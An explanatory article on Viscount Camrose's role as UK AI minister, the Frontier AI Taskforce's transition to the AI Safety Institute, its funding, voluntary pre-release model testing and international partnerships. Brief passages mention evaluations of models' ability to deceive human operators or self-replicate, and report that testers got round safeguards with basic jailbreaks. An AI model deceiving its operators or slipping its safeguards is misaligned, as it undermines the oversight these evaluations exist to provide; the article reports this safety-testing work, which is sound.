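# Viscount Camrose on the Frontier AI Taskforce and the UK AI Safety Institute

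## From taskforce to institute: the minister, the new body and its money

Jonathan Berry, 5th Viscount Camrose, is a Conservative member of the House of Lords who was the United Kingdom's first minister for artificial intelligence (AI) and intellectual property, from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024. During his tenure, the government set up a small unit to study frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and then made the unit permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The institute's staff test such models to find out what they can do, how they might cause harm and how well their safeguards work. Camrose was one of the ministers who had to explain why the staff had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

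Camrose was a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest of the three ministerial ranks, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He answered for the government on AI in the Lords because Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, sat in the Commons. A Lords committee was also holding an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Camrose neither founded nor ran the institute. Donelan and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced the original taskforce, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it.

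Camrose's statements vary in how well they show what he thought. Written answers are weak evidence because civil servants draft them, though they go out in a minister's name. Repeated ministerial statements are weaker still. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), for example, is the text of a Commons statement of 19 September 2023, which Camrose repeated in the Lords that day. Oral questions are more revealing because the department prepares the first answer but peers then ask follow-ups without notice. The best evidence is the hearing of 28 November 2023, the last public session of the large language models inquiry, where Camrose took questions alongside two DSIT officials. It is transcribed in the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Even there, some of his answers closely resemble text that DSIT had already published.

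### How the taskforce became the institute

In March 2023, the month Camrose took office, the government published a White Paper on AI regulation. It left AI to existing regulators, who would work from five shared principles, and proposed no new AI law at that stage. In April Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million of start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on). Hogarth became chair in June. On 24 July Camrose told peers that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (Hansard, 2023). The post was unpaid, and Hogarth had to give up valuable stakes in AI companies to take it.

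Ministers renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk at the frontier, but it still had a double brief. In a written answer later that month, *Artificial Intelligence*, Camrose (2023) described its mission as improving UK capabilities through the safe use of foundation models, in public services as well as business, and evaluating their risks. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September records Baroness Harding, a committee member, asking Hogarth whether he was working on risks at the expense of opportunities. He called it "a sequencing challenge" and said the team would turn to opportunities once it had got to grips with the risks.

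Seven weeks later the government split the taskforce's work between a new institute and DSIT. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and DSIT launched it on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted for governments and companies at Bletchley Park. According to the launch document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, along with its research team, Hogarth and his advisory board. DSIT remained responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute did not yet have a chief executive.

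At the November hearing, Harding treated the institute as an existing body with a new name. When Camrose said in his defence that it had existed in its present form for only about a month, she replied that this was because its name had changed twice. "Well, no, its form has also been changed," he said. He was partly right, since the institute was permanent and had a narrower job. But the same people were doing that job in the same department, and no Act of Parliament created the institute or gave it duties of its own. In 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* still described it as a directorate, or division, of DSIT.

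Donelan (2023) set a further limit on the day of the launch. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, she wrote that the institute was "not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". This meant that its staff could test a model and report their findings, but could not license it, fine its maker or delay its release. DSIT's launch document added that the institute would not declare any system "safe", that its evaluations were not a pass/fail test, and that it would bear no responsibility for release decisions. Its findings were meant to inform the regulators and ministers who did have powers, under the scheme set out in the White Paper.

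By November, the White Paper seemed to reflect an earlier mood. Stowell opened that month's hearing by asking Camrose whether the government wanted to make the UK a hub for AI safety or to cash in on the technology. He called this a false dichotomy, arguing that people will not adopt AI they have no reason to trust. She then asked whether the emphasis had at least shifted towards safety since March. "I do acknowledge that," he said, and he allowed that the paper's tone had "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety", though he insisted that its content had not. This was a real concession but a limited one, because it left the policy unchanged.

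Camrose was more confident about speed. The government had recently disbanded the AI Council, an outside advisory group. He told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that nothing was wrong with the council's members, whose terms had ended, but that its quarterly meetings kept officials constantly preparing for one meeting or responding to the last. He wanted officials to get advice whenever they needed it. The taskforce, which Hogarth liked to call a start-up inside government, suited that preference well.

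### What the institute was for

Camrose told the committee that the institute would have three purposes. It would develop and run evaluations of frontier AI systems to characterise their risk and level of safety, carry out or support basic research on AI safety, and help information flow within the country and between countries. The launch document lists the same three functions in the same order and nearly the same words, so they are better read as the department's position than as his own analysis.

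DSIT had spelled out what the first purpose would involve. Early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

- abilities that could help someone do deliberate harm, for example in cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
- the strength of a system's safeguards, including attempts by the testers to break them
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or self-replication.

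Camrose went further than the launch document on the institute's third purpose, information exchange. He called it "deeply important" and described the institute as the UK's main international interface, which would bring national regimes together and "get them singing in harmony". He argued that any country's AI rules would have to work alongside everyone else's. The launch document describes this purpose more modestly, as sharing test results and opening channels between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It is a little odd to give the job of harmonising regulation to a body that does not regulate, though it makes sense if shared evidence has to come before shared rules.

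Harding then asked whether the institute was the same thing as the central AI risk function promised in the White Paper. Camrose said that it was not. The risk function was a team within DSIT that scanned for emerging risks, with a focus on present-day technology, and helped existing regulators improve their capability. The institute provided "more of a leadership role" on top of that. His officials explained the difference more clearly. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the deputy director for AI regulation, said that the risk function looked at all AI risks, including those arising from how widely people adopt a system and who is vulnerable to it. Sam Cannicott, her counterpart for AI capability, said that the institute would test frontier models and feed the results into that wider picture. He noted that, until then, industry had done almost all such testing.

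Harding also asked what the risk function cost and how many people worked in it. Greenhalgh did not know its specific budget and offered to write.

### The money

Harding mistakenly thought the institute had a budget of £100 million a year, and asked how much of this year's money it had spent and on what. Camrose said he thought the budget was "about £65 million a year for the remainder of the decade", or £400 million in all, provided the institute showed that it continued to add value. The £100 million was the taskforce's start-up funding. Camrose did not say how much the institute had spent so far.

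The sums roughly work. If the remainder of the decade means the six financial years from 2024–25 to 2029–30, then

6 × £65 million = £390 million,

which rounds to his total. The launch document contains neither number. DSIT promised only to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could demonstrate a continuing need for it. Camrose therefore put a figure on a promise that the department had left vague. One thing remains unclear. DSIT described the 2024–25 money as the taskforce's funding, so the first of the six years may overlap with the £100 million announced in April 2023. Anyone who adds £100 million to £400 million risks counting some of it twice.

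Camrose was also generous in calling the £400 million "committed", since the money depended on a future test and on future governments. Others soon stopped mentioning the condition. A few minutes later Harding referred to "a £400 million budget", and in May 2024 Stowell told the government in a letter, quoted by Computer Weekly, that it had "allocated circa £400m" to the institute. She was contrasting this with how little effort she thought ministers had put into copyright.

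Camrose said the money would go mostly on people, both the institute's own staff and outside experts, and then on computing power and a highly secure place to work. Hogarth had likewise told the committee in September that recruitment was his main expense and that his candidates could earn ten times as much in the private sector. Harding asked for the split between staff and computing costs, and Camrose agreed to provide detail in writing. He wrote to Stowell on 8 December, and the committee published the *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose* (2024) on 9 January. A split of the budget would not have shown all the institute's resources, because DSIT had also promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers with its own budget.

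Later governments continued to fund the institute. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World. That is £80 million a year if spread over the three years for which the review set day-to-day budgets, or £60 million if spread over four. Both figures are close to Camrose's. Most recently, on 24 October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying how many years it was for.

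### Two boasts

Camrose told the November hearing that the UK had invested "more than any nation" in acquiring knowledge and evidence about frontier AI. DSIT had made a similar claim in the launch document, citing the £100 million and saying that no other country was providing more funding for AI safety. Neither Camrose nor DSIT gave a figure for any other country.

The claim may well have been true in November 2023, when hardly any government had a unit of this kind. But the £100 million is poor evidence for it, because ministers had announced that sum for a taskforce whose job included finding uses for AI in public services and building up national capability. DSIT kept those functions for itself when it created the institute, so only part of the money was for AI safety. Other countries were also spending heavily on AI more broadly. At the September hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI,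 a London-based developer, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that France had put €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into wider work on language models. None of that was safety spending as DSIT used the term, but it was far more than the UK's £100 million, and France would have been ahead if the claim had been about investment in AI generally.

Camrose's other boast was about expertise. On 4 December 2023 Baroness Stuart, who oversaw civil service recruitment as First Civil Service Commissioner, asked him whether the government would have the skills to regulate AI. He replied that when the taskforce began, senior officials had "a total of three years of PhD-level experience in AI safety" and that "that number is now 150" (Hansard, 2023). The figure referred to years of combined experience, but a peer listening could easily have thought he meant 150 scientists.

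The figure is in years and comes from the taskforce's second progress report, DSIT's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), which Hogarth wrote. He reported that in June the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks into the taskforce's work, the team had 50 years of combined experience, and by 30 October it had 150. Camrose quoted the figures correctly but misdescribed what they measured. Hogarth was counting experience in frontier AI research, which is broader than AI safety, across a research team rather than among senior officials.

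Hogarth told the committee in September that he had ten people with real frontier expertise, at about the time he was claiming 50 years of experience between them. At five years each, a rough guess would put the October team at around 30 people, or fewer if the later recruits were more senior. Pooled years also make a team sound more impressive, since one professor with three decades of experience adds as much to the total as ten people fresh from a doctorate.

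Camrose then said that the UK government had "probably the greatest concentration" of AI safety researchers working for any nation. This is believable, because Hogarth's team described itself as the first inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models, and even a small team could be the largest if few others existed. It was less satisfactory as a reply to Stuart, because she had asked about the skills to regulate and he cited the staff of a body that, on Donelan's account, was not a regulator.

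### Who the institute answers to

In April 2024 a peer asked how the institute would report its findings to Parliament. Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 9 May that the institute reported to the secretary of state, who would update Parliament "in the usual way". The institute would publish findings where appropriate, after considering commercial secrets, other sensitive material and national security. The department-drafted answer set no timetable and gave no committee a right to see unpublished results. Accountability for spending was clearer, because the taskforce's civil servants had worked under DSIT's permanent secretary, who as accounting officer answers to Parliament for the department's money.

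Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected its focus on risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that a minister told peers the institute would form part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

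The institute now writes directly to the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter warning about AI companies using AI to build their next models. He chose to read passages from it to a committee of MPs the next day, as the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows, and published the full letter that afternoon.

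## Voluntary access to companies' models before release

The institute could not require companies to share their models, so its staff could test only what the public could already use or what a company chose to show them. Camrose told peers several times that the leading companies had chosen to co-operate. Between September and November 2023 he made increasingly strong claims about what the companies had promised, and by November his claims went further than the texts the government had published.

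### What access means in practice

In the simplest form of access, testers use an application programming interface (API) to send questions to a finished model on a company's computers and read the replies. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, explains that testers usually had this kind of access and could not examine the training data. Testers can learn a good deal this way, but companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide knowledge that a determined user might still extract.

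Deeper access helps with that problem. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several ways of finding out what a model can do, including fine-tuning it (training it further) on questions from the field being tested, getting round its safeguards and connecting it to software tools. Even with these methods, the institute's staff thought they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to match the most that a well-motivated attacker could achieve. A reassuring result from shallow access is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, though an alarming result is still informative.

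Early access also matters because a company can fix faults more easily before launch. AISI sorted its tests into three tiers. Automated tests took a week or two, including quality checks and the report, and tests with more manual work took about as long. The most thorough tests, in which experts try at length to misuse a model, could take several weeks. If a company offers a model only a few days before launch, AISI therefore has time for little more than the automated tests.

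A company that gives early access may still change the model between the test and the launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", where testers examine one version and the public gets another. This is one reason to test models after release as well, as the AI Safety Institute does.

Companies test their own models. The argument for outside testing is that the tester has no stake in the result, and a state body can also use secret information about national security threats that a company would never see.

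### What Camrose said the companies had promised

In his written answer of 28 September 2023, Camrose told peers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to providing "deep access" to their models, so that the taskforce's researchers would have all the tools they needed. He did not define "deep access" in the answer or say whether it would come before release. The phrase could reasonably mean more than access through an API.

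The companies next published safety policies, as Donelan had asked leading developers to do. On 27 October, LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published policies covering nine areas that the government had proposed. The UK Government list also included a seventh company, Inflection, a smaller American developer. The policies described how each company said it managed risk, but they did not give anyone access to a model. Officials noted in the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that companies were not required to follow the government's own list of good practices.

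On 14 November, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, asked whether the law should make developers publish the data and intellectual property they train on. According to Parallel Parliament (2023), which republishes Hansard, Camrose replied that companies had published their safety policies at the secretary of state's request and that these would contribute to "a race to the top". The idea was that companies would compete to look safe once outsiders could compare them. He said of putting the practices into regulation, "that is something we continue to look at".

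*AI safety policies*, an assessment by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, scored the companies' documents against the government's list of best practice, giving Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Most of the points Anthropic lost were for controls and audits of training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. Holmes had asked about training data, and Camrose cited the documents in reply, although Anthropic's was weakest on that subject.

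### The agreement at Bletchley

The companies' most important promise was supposed to have come from a session at the Bletchley summit on 2 November. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement of what that session agreed, not a treaty or a contract. The participants were ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after release.

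The statement does not commit any company to giving the institute a model. It also gives governments a fairly narrow role, in which each would see that external evaluations took place for frontier models "developed within their countries". Google DeepMind is based in London, but most of the other companies were American, so on this wording the US government was mainly responsible for seeing that their models were tested. The participants added that governments kept their responsibility to protect their own citizens from models deployed in their countries.

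Ministers described the outcome more boldly. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". A week later Camrose repeated in the Lords a written statement by Paul Scully, the minister for tech. In that statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, Scully (2023) reported that companies had agreed to "support" independent testing of the next iteration of their models, and that the UK had welcomed commitments companies made at the summit to work with the institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing".

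Scully's sentence is the best published support for what Camrose later said, and it goes well beyond the chair's statement. Companies may have given ministers private assurances, but Scully did not name the companies that had made the commitments or say how deep the access would be, how long before a launch it would start, or what would happen if the testers found a fault.

### "Voluntarily and uniquely to us"

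On 28 November the Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose whether voluntary commitments on safety testing were adequate. Camrose told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the largest AI labs had "all agreed to hand over" their safety plans and models for evaluation, and that they had done so "voluntarily and uniquely to us".

He was conflating two things here. Seven companies had published their safety plans, but on access to models, the government had said in writing only that companies would support testing and work with the institute to allow it. "Hand over" also misleadingly describes API access, under which the model never leaves the company's computers. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official beside him, was more careful. Her examples of what the voluntary approach had achieved were the secretary of state's request for safety policies and "voluntary agreements", and she did not say that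 every large lab had promised its models.

"Uniquely" is harder to judge. It may have been true in practice, since the UK had a team ready to test models and other governments were only starting to build theirs. But it misdescribed the promise, or at least conflicted with a statement by Scully that Camrose had repeated nineteen days earlier. In it, Scully also welcomed companies' commitments to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one.

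Stowell then asked whether Chinese companies had signed up. "No, not with us, anyway," Camrose said, adding that he was not privy to their arrangements with their own government. He said the companies on his list were mostly American, with Mistral AI of France as the exception. The chair's statement on testing likewise lists neither China nor any Chinese company. China had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI the day before, so people could easily have assumed that it had joined the testing plan too.

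Camrose gave the committee two reasons for preferring a voluntary scheme. Testing and iteration would let the government create "smarter interventions" when it needed them, and the approach "brings the industry with us", whereas a new set of rules from above would not. The bishop objected that, to a layman, this sounded like a degree of control over the technology but not over the commercial drive behind it. Camrose replied that he would not call commerce the principal driver, and that the companies were working with the government in a spirit of openness.

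His first reason is a good one if the institute sees enough models, early enough and in enough depth, to learn what rules would help. That access is supposed to follow from his second reason, so the whole argument depends on the companies' goodwill. The companies most willing to share a model may also be the ones with the least to hide, in which case evidence from volunteers will make the industry look safer than it is.

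### What the companies gave

The Bletchley texts had left open how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found flaws. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reports that companies were asking about both by early 2024. Hogarth answered that companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice". It had tested several unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra.

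The Ada Lovelace Institute named Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having promised access before release. In mid-May 2024 it cited recent press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide this access for their latest models. It did not say which one had provided it, but Google DeepMind is the most likely, given the Gemini test.

Hogarth was more positive in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published on 20 May. He wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release, as the chancellor had announced in the spring Budget, and that leading companies had shown "real engagement" on such testing. He named neither the model nor the companies. His account of one completed test and engagement from companies is compatible with the press reports.

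The institute published its first technical results the same day, but they are little evidence of whether companies had kept their word, because the five models tested were already public and the institute did not need the Bletchley agreement to test them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not name their makers. AISI (2024) put more than 600 privately written questions on chemistry and biology to the models and set them hacking puzzles. The models solved simple, high-school-level puzzles but struggled with university-level ones. All five were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", or prompts that get round a model's safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. The findings gave the institute a baseline for judging later models. But withholding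 the models' names did not help Camrose's race to the top, because a customer could not tell which product had the weak safeguards and a company had little reason to fear embarrassment.

A clearer case came in June, when Anthropic disclosed in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, its announcement of a new model, that it had given the model to the institute for testing before release. *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) called this "a rare move" and reported that the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind so far. If Google and Google DeepMind count as one, that is two of the nine companies listed in the Bletchley testing statement, seven months after Camrose had said that the largest labs had all agreed. Some of the other seven may have had no new frontier model to offer in that time, so the count does not prove that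 all seven broke a promise.

The depth of this access is less clear. In the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman (2024), a commentator who follows AI companies' safety practices, inferred that the institute got only the shallowest kind, reasoning that Anthropic would have said so if it had offered more. This inference relies on what Anthropic didn't say and could easily be wrong. Still, Anthropic was one of the three companies that Camrose had credited with promising "deep access", and its announcement was an obvious place to mention it.

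The institute tested many more models after Camrose left office. In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess the effect of making tests before release compulsory. Kanishka Narayan, the Labour minister who answered, did not give an assessment. He said the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration" with leading developers. That is an increase from the single test that Hogarth had reported, but the total includes tests after release, which do not depend on the companies' promise.

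Google DeepMind was among the first companies to give the institute access to its models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the institute access to it. That September, Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups were worried that the company was failing to keep its commitments, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies.

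Google DeepMind did give the institute its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. Citing this, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied on 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. This secrecy may be justified, since news of a test could reveal that a launch is near. But Parliament cannot check whether a company has kept its promise unless the company or the institute discloses it.

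The most recent evidence is better for the voluntary scheme. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 article from the American think tank CEPA, reports that the institute had recently reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which had shared frontier models before deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute had named the same four companies two years earlier. CEPA's article does not mention xAI or Meta, both of which took part in the Bletchley session.

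### Regulatory capture

A body that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to keep them happy. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the officials meant to oversee it. At the November hearing, Stowell asked Camrose what arrangements his department had, and how he felt about avoiding capture.

When Stowell asked how officials would stay independent of the companies whose models they tested, Camrose talked mostly about competition. He told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government would not have done a good job if the companies that succeeded in AI were simply the ones that had succeeded before. He defended the number of large companies at Bletchley by saying they were closest to producing frontier models, and said the government wanted to help smaller ones with skills and computing power. This was a reasonable answer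 to a worry about monopoly, but it did not address Stowell's question.

The committee returned to the subject in its February 2024 report, warning of a "real and growing" risk of capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It recommended that the government make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and introduce stronger governance and transparency measures at DSIT and the institute. It also thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

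In the government's response that April, Donelan (2024) agreed that it was important to guard against conflicts of interest. She said that everyone joining the institute's research unit already had to declare their conflicts, which officials managed through a process agreed by DSIT's permanent secretary. Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May that she was disappointed. She argued that safeguards against capture needed to "go beyond declaring interests" because the government was increasingly relying on outside technical experts to shape its standards and policies. She added that even an unfounded impression of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

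Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that competition was already a core aim of the government's plan for digital regulation, which partly met the first recommendation. She offered no new measure on the second, but said that the government had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality" and that the institute had built a team with experience from leading AI companies. The institute could hardly have found people able to test frontier models anywhere else, but their links to those companies were part of what worried Stowell. Declaring interests can deal with a researcher's shares in a former employer, but not with the institute's own need to stay on good terms with companies that could refuse it access to their next model.

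## Partnerships with other governments

Most of the companies at Bletchley were American, so the institute's access to their models depended on the US government as well as the companies. Camrose's broader reason for working with other governments was that companies develop AI in many countries and sell it across borders. He wanted national rules to be interoperable, meaning that a firm could follow one country's rules without breaking another's.

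On 24 October 2023, a week before the summit, Lord Kirkhope, a Conservative peer, asked how British AI firms could be certain of selling into every market (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Camrose agreed that there was an "essential need for interoperability" and said the UK was already working on it in forums including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20 and the UN. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, then asked about banning software that impersonates politicians. Camrose said he could not see "any pathway to banning these technologies unilaterally", because their developers could be anywhere.

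This is a good argument against controlling where people build AI, but a weaker one against controlling what they offer in Britain. Camrose accepted the distinction when Colville raised deepfakes again on 4 December. In Hansard, he separates making deepfakes, which mostly happens overseas, where "we can do very little", from presenting them to British users, which the Online Safety Act restricts. He did not apply this reasoning to frontier models, although the UK could in principle set conditions for offering a model to its residents wherever the company trained it.

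By the November hearing, Camrose had given the institute the leading part in this diplomacy, as the UK's "principal interface" abroad.

### The first partners

Camrose told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the institute had so far worked mainly with the United States and Singapore, because they had shown "an immediate willingness to proceed" at the Bletchley summit. He did not describe the work. The institute was less than four weeks old, and its staff were also preparing for the next summit, in South Korea, and hosting a report on the state of AI science led by the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

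On 14 November Camrose told peers that Bengio's report would improve the government's understanding "so that evidence-based legislation can then as necessary be put in place", according to Parallel Parliament. Three weeks later Lord Browne, a Labour peer, asked what ministers were doing "apart from waiting for Professor Bengio's report". Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025. The report gave governments a shared summary of the research but made no policy recommendations, so ministers still had to decide how much evidence would justify a law.

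Camrose's most concrete example of co-operation to the committee was a set of guidelines for developing AI securely, which he had launched the day before the hearing. He said that 23 agencies in 18 countries had agreed to them, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) has the same figures. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote the guidelines with its American counterpart and 21 other agencies and ministries.

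The guidelines show that many governments could agree on technical advice within months. They are weaker evidence for the institute's role as principal interface, because the NCSC led the work and already had counterparts abroad. Camrose was fair to call them "a good example of the international interoperability" of a standard, but developers were free to ignore them, and it is much easier to make advice interoperable than to do the same with law.

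### Closer to the US than to the EU

Camrose told peers on 14 November that the government felt "very closely aligned to the US approach", and described the difference with the EU as "slightly different philosophies". On 4 December Lord Vaizey, a Conservative peer, asked what the government had been discussing with the EU. Camrose said that ministers and officials spoke regularly to both the US and the EU, but that for now the UK was "more closely aligned to the US approach", which he thought very similar to its own.

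Camrose was right about the EU. Its negotiators were finishing the AI Act, a single law covering many uses of AI, with fines for companies that broke it. Within a week of his answer to Vaizey, they reached a political deal that included duties on developers of general-purpose models. The UK was not preparing such a law.

The comparison with the US is more complicated because President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Two Labour peers used the order against Camrose. Lord Bassam said on 14 November that the US and the EU were "moving ahead", and Lord Browne said on 4 December that executive orders had committed the US to "specific regulatory guardrails".

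Much of Biden's order resembled the British approach. He told existing federal agencies to deal with AI in their own fields without waiting for Congress to pass a general AI law. But he also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it was protecting the model from theft, and the results of its own safety tests. The UK had no comparable requirement. Camrose's claim was therefore reasonable for AI regulation in general but misleading on frontier AI, which was the institute's whole subject.

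On 24 October, Baroness Jones, for Labour, asked Camrose about reports that big technology companies would agree voluntary guidelines at the summit. He replied that companies had made the voluntary agreement with the White House, and that "it needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary". Six days later, Biden's order made part of that agreement compulsory, but the UK did not do the same.

The peers' case had limits too. The order let American officials require a company's test results but gave them no right to demand the model and test it themselves, so the two countries were in the same position on that point. The threshold was also higher than the computing power thought to have been used to train any model then on the market. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which brought American policy closer to Camrose's description than it had been when he gave it.

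Browne made a stronger argument on 14 November, which did not depend on the details of the order. He said that British companies would follow American and European rules anyway because they wanted to trade in those markets, and that the UK would be "left with external regulation and none of our own". Camrose answered that the UK wanted its regulation to be highly interoperable and that data protection, equality and competition law already applied to AI. That was a fair correction if Browne meant that AI in Britain was unregulated, but Camrose did not explain how the UK would influence other countries' rules for frontier developers without having any of its own. The institute's research was the most plausible answer, since governments short of expertise might adopt British testing methods even without a British law to copy.

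### The memorandum with the United States

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' AI safety institutes. The US had set up its institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Donelan reported the agreement to MPs on 16 April, and the same statement appeared in the Lords that day under Camrose's name. UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) shows that the statement kept Donelan's wording, including the sentence "I launched the AI Safety Institute".

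The two governments said that they intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research into AI safety
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across the institutes' work, subject to national laws and to contracts.

The promises were modest and gave neither institute any power over a company. The one test the governments specified was on a publicly available model, so it didn't need a developer's consent, and they agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges. The mention of contracts also mattered, because a company could give one institute early access on terms that stopped it from sharing the results with the other. Donelan's statement includes no budget or deadline, and it would not have prevented either government from restricting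 the other's access to models.

Still, shared methods were worth pursuing. If two institutes test the same model differently and get different results, a company can cite whichever result suits it, and neither government can easily rely on the other's work.

### Seoul and the network of institutes

The UK and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to co-operate on the science of AI safety: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They wanted their institutes to work as a network, sharing information and making their methods compatible. Like the April memorandum, the statement set out intentions and carried no penalty for failing to act on them. The UK announced a separate partnership with Canada that month.

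Just before the summit, Donelan had announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco. The move was partly diplomatic, since it would bring British staff closer to their American counterparts. It would also put them near the leading AI companies and their employees, which may have mattered more because the institute relied on both.

The network met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024, four months after Camrose left office. A NIST fact sheet lists ten founding members, with the US as the first chair. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not listed separately, and Kenya had joined.

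### The joint tests

Before the November meeting, experts from the US, the UK and Singapore led the network's first joint testing exercise, on a public model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. NIST did not present this as the test promised in the memorandum, but the exercise fits the description. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said that the exercise was mainly about methods, and the most useful finding was that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation can change the result.

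The British and American institutes also went beyond the memorandum by testing unreleased models together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the first case, in autumn 2024. Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period and received their findings before it released the model on 22 October. NIST reported that the institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release that December.

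The Claude evaluation was only loosely joint, because the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". In cybersecurity, the US institute used 40 public challenges, of which the model solved 32.5%, a little below the 35% of the best comparison model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and reported that the model solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, but a shared approach was supposed to remove mismatches like this, where the new model did slightly worse than the comparison model in one country's test and better in the other's. The safeguard results agreed, since both institutes could get round the versions they tested.

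The US then seems to have stopped taking part in the network's tests. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. It names Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders and does not list the US as a participant. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third test, which covered AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and does not list the US either. Singapore took part in all three tests, so it has been the steadier participant of the two early partners Camrose named.

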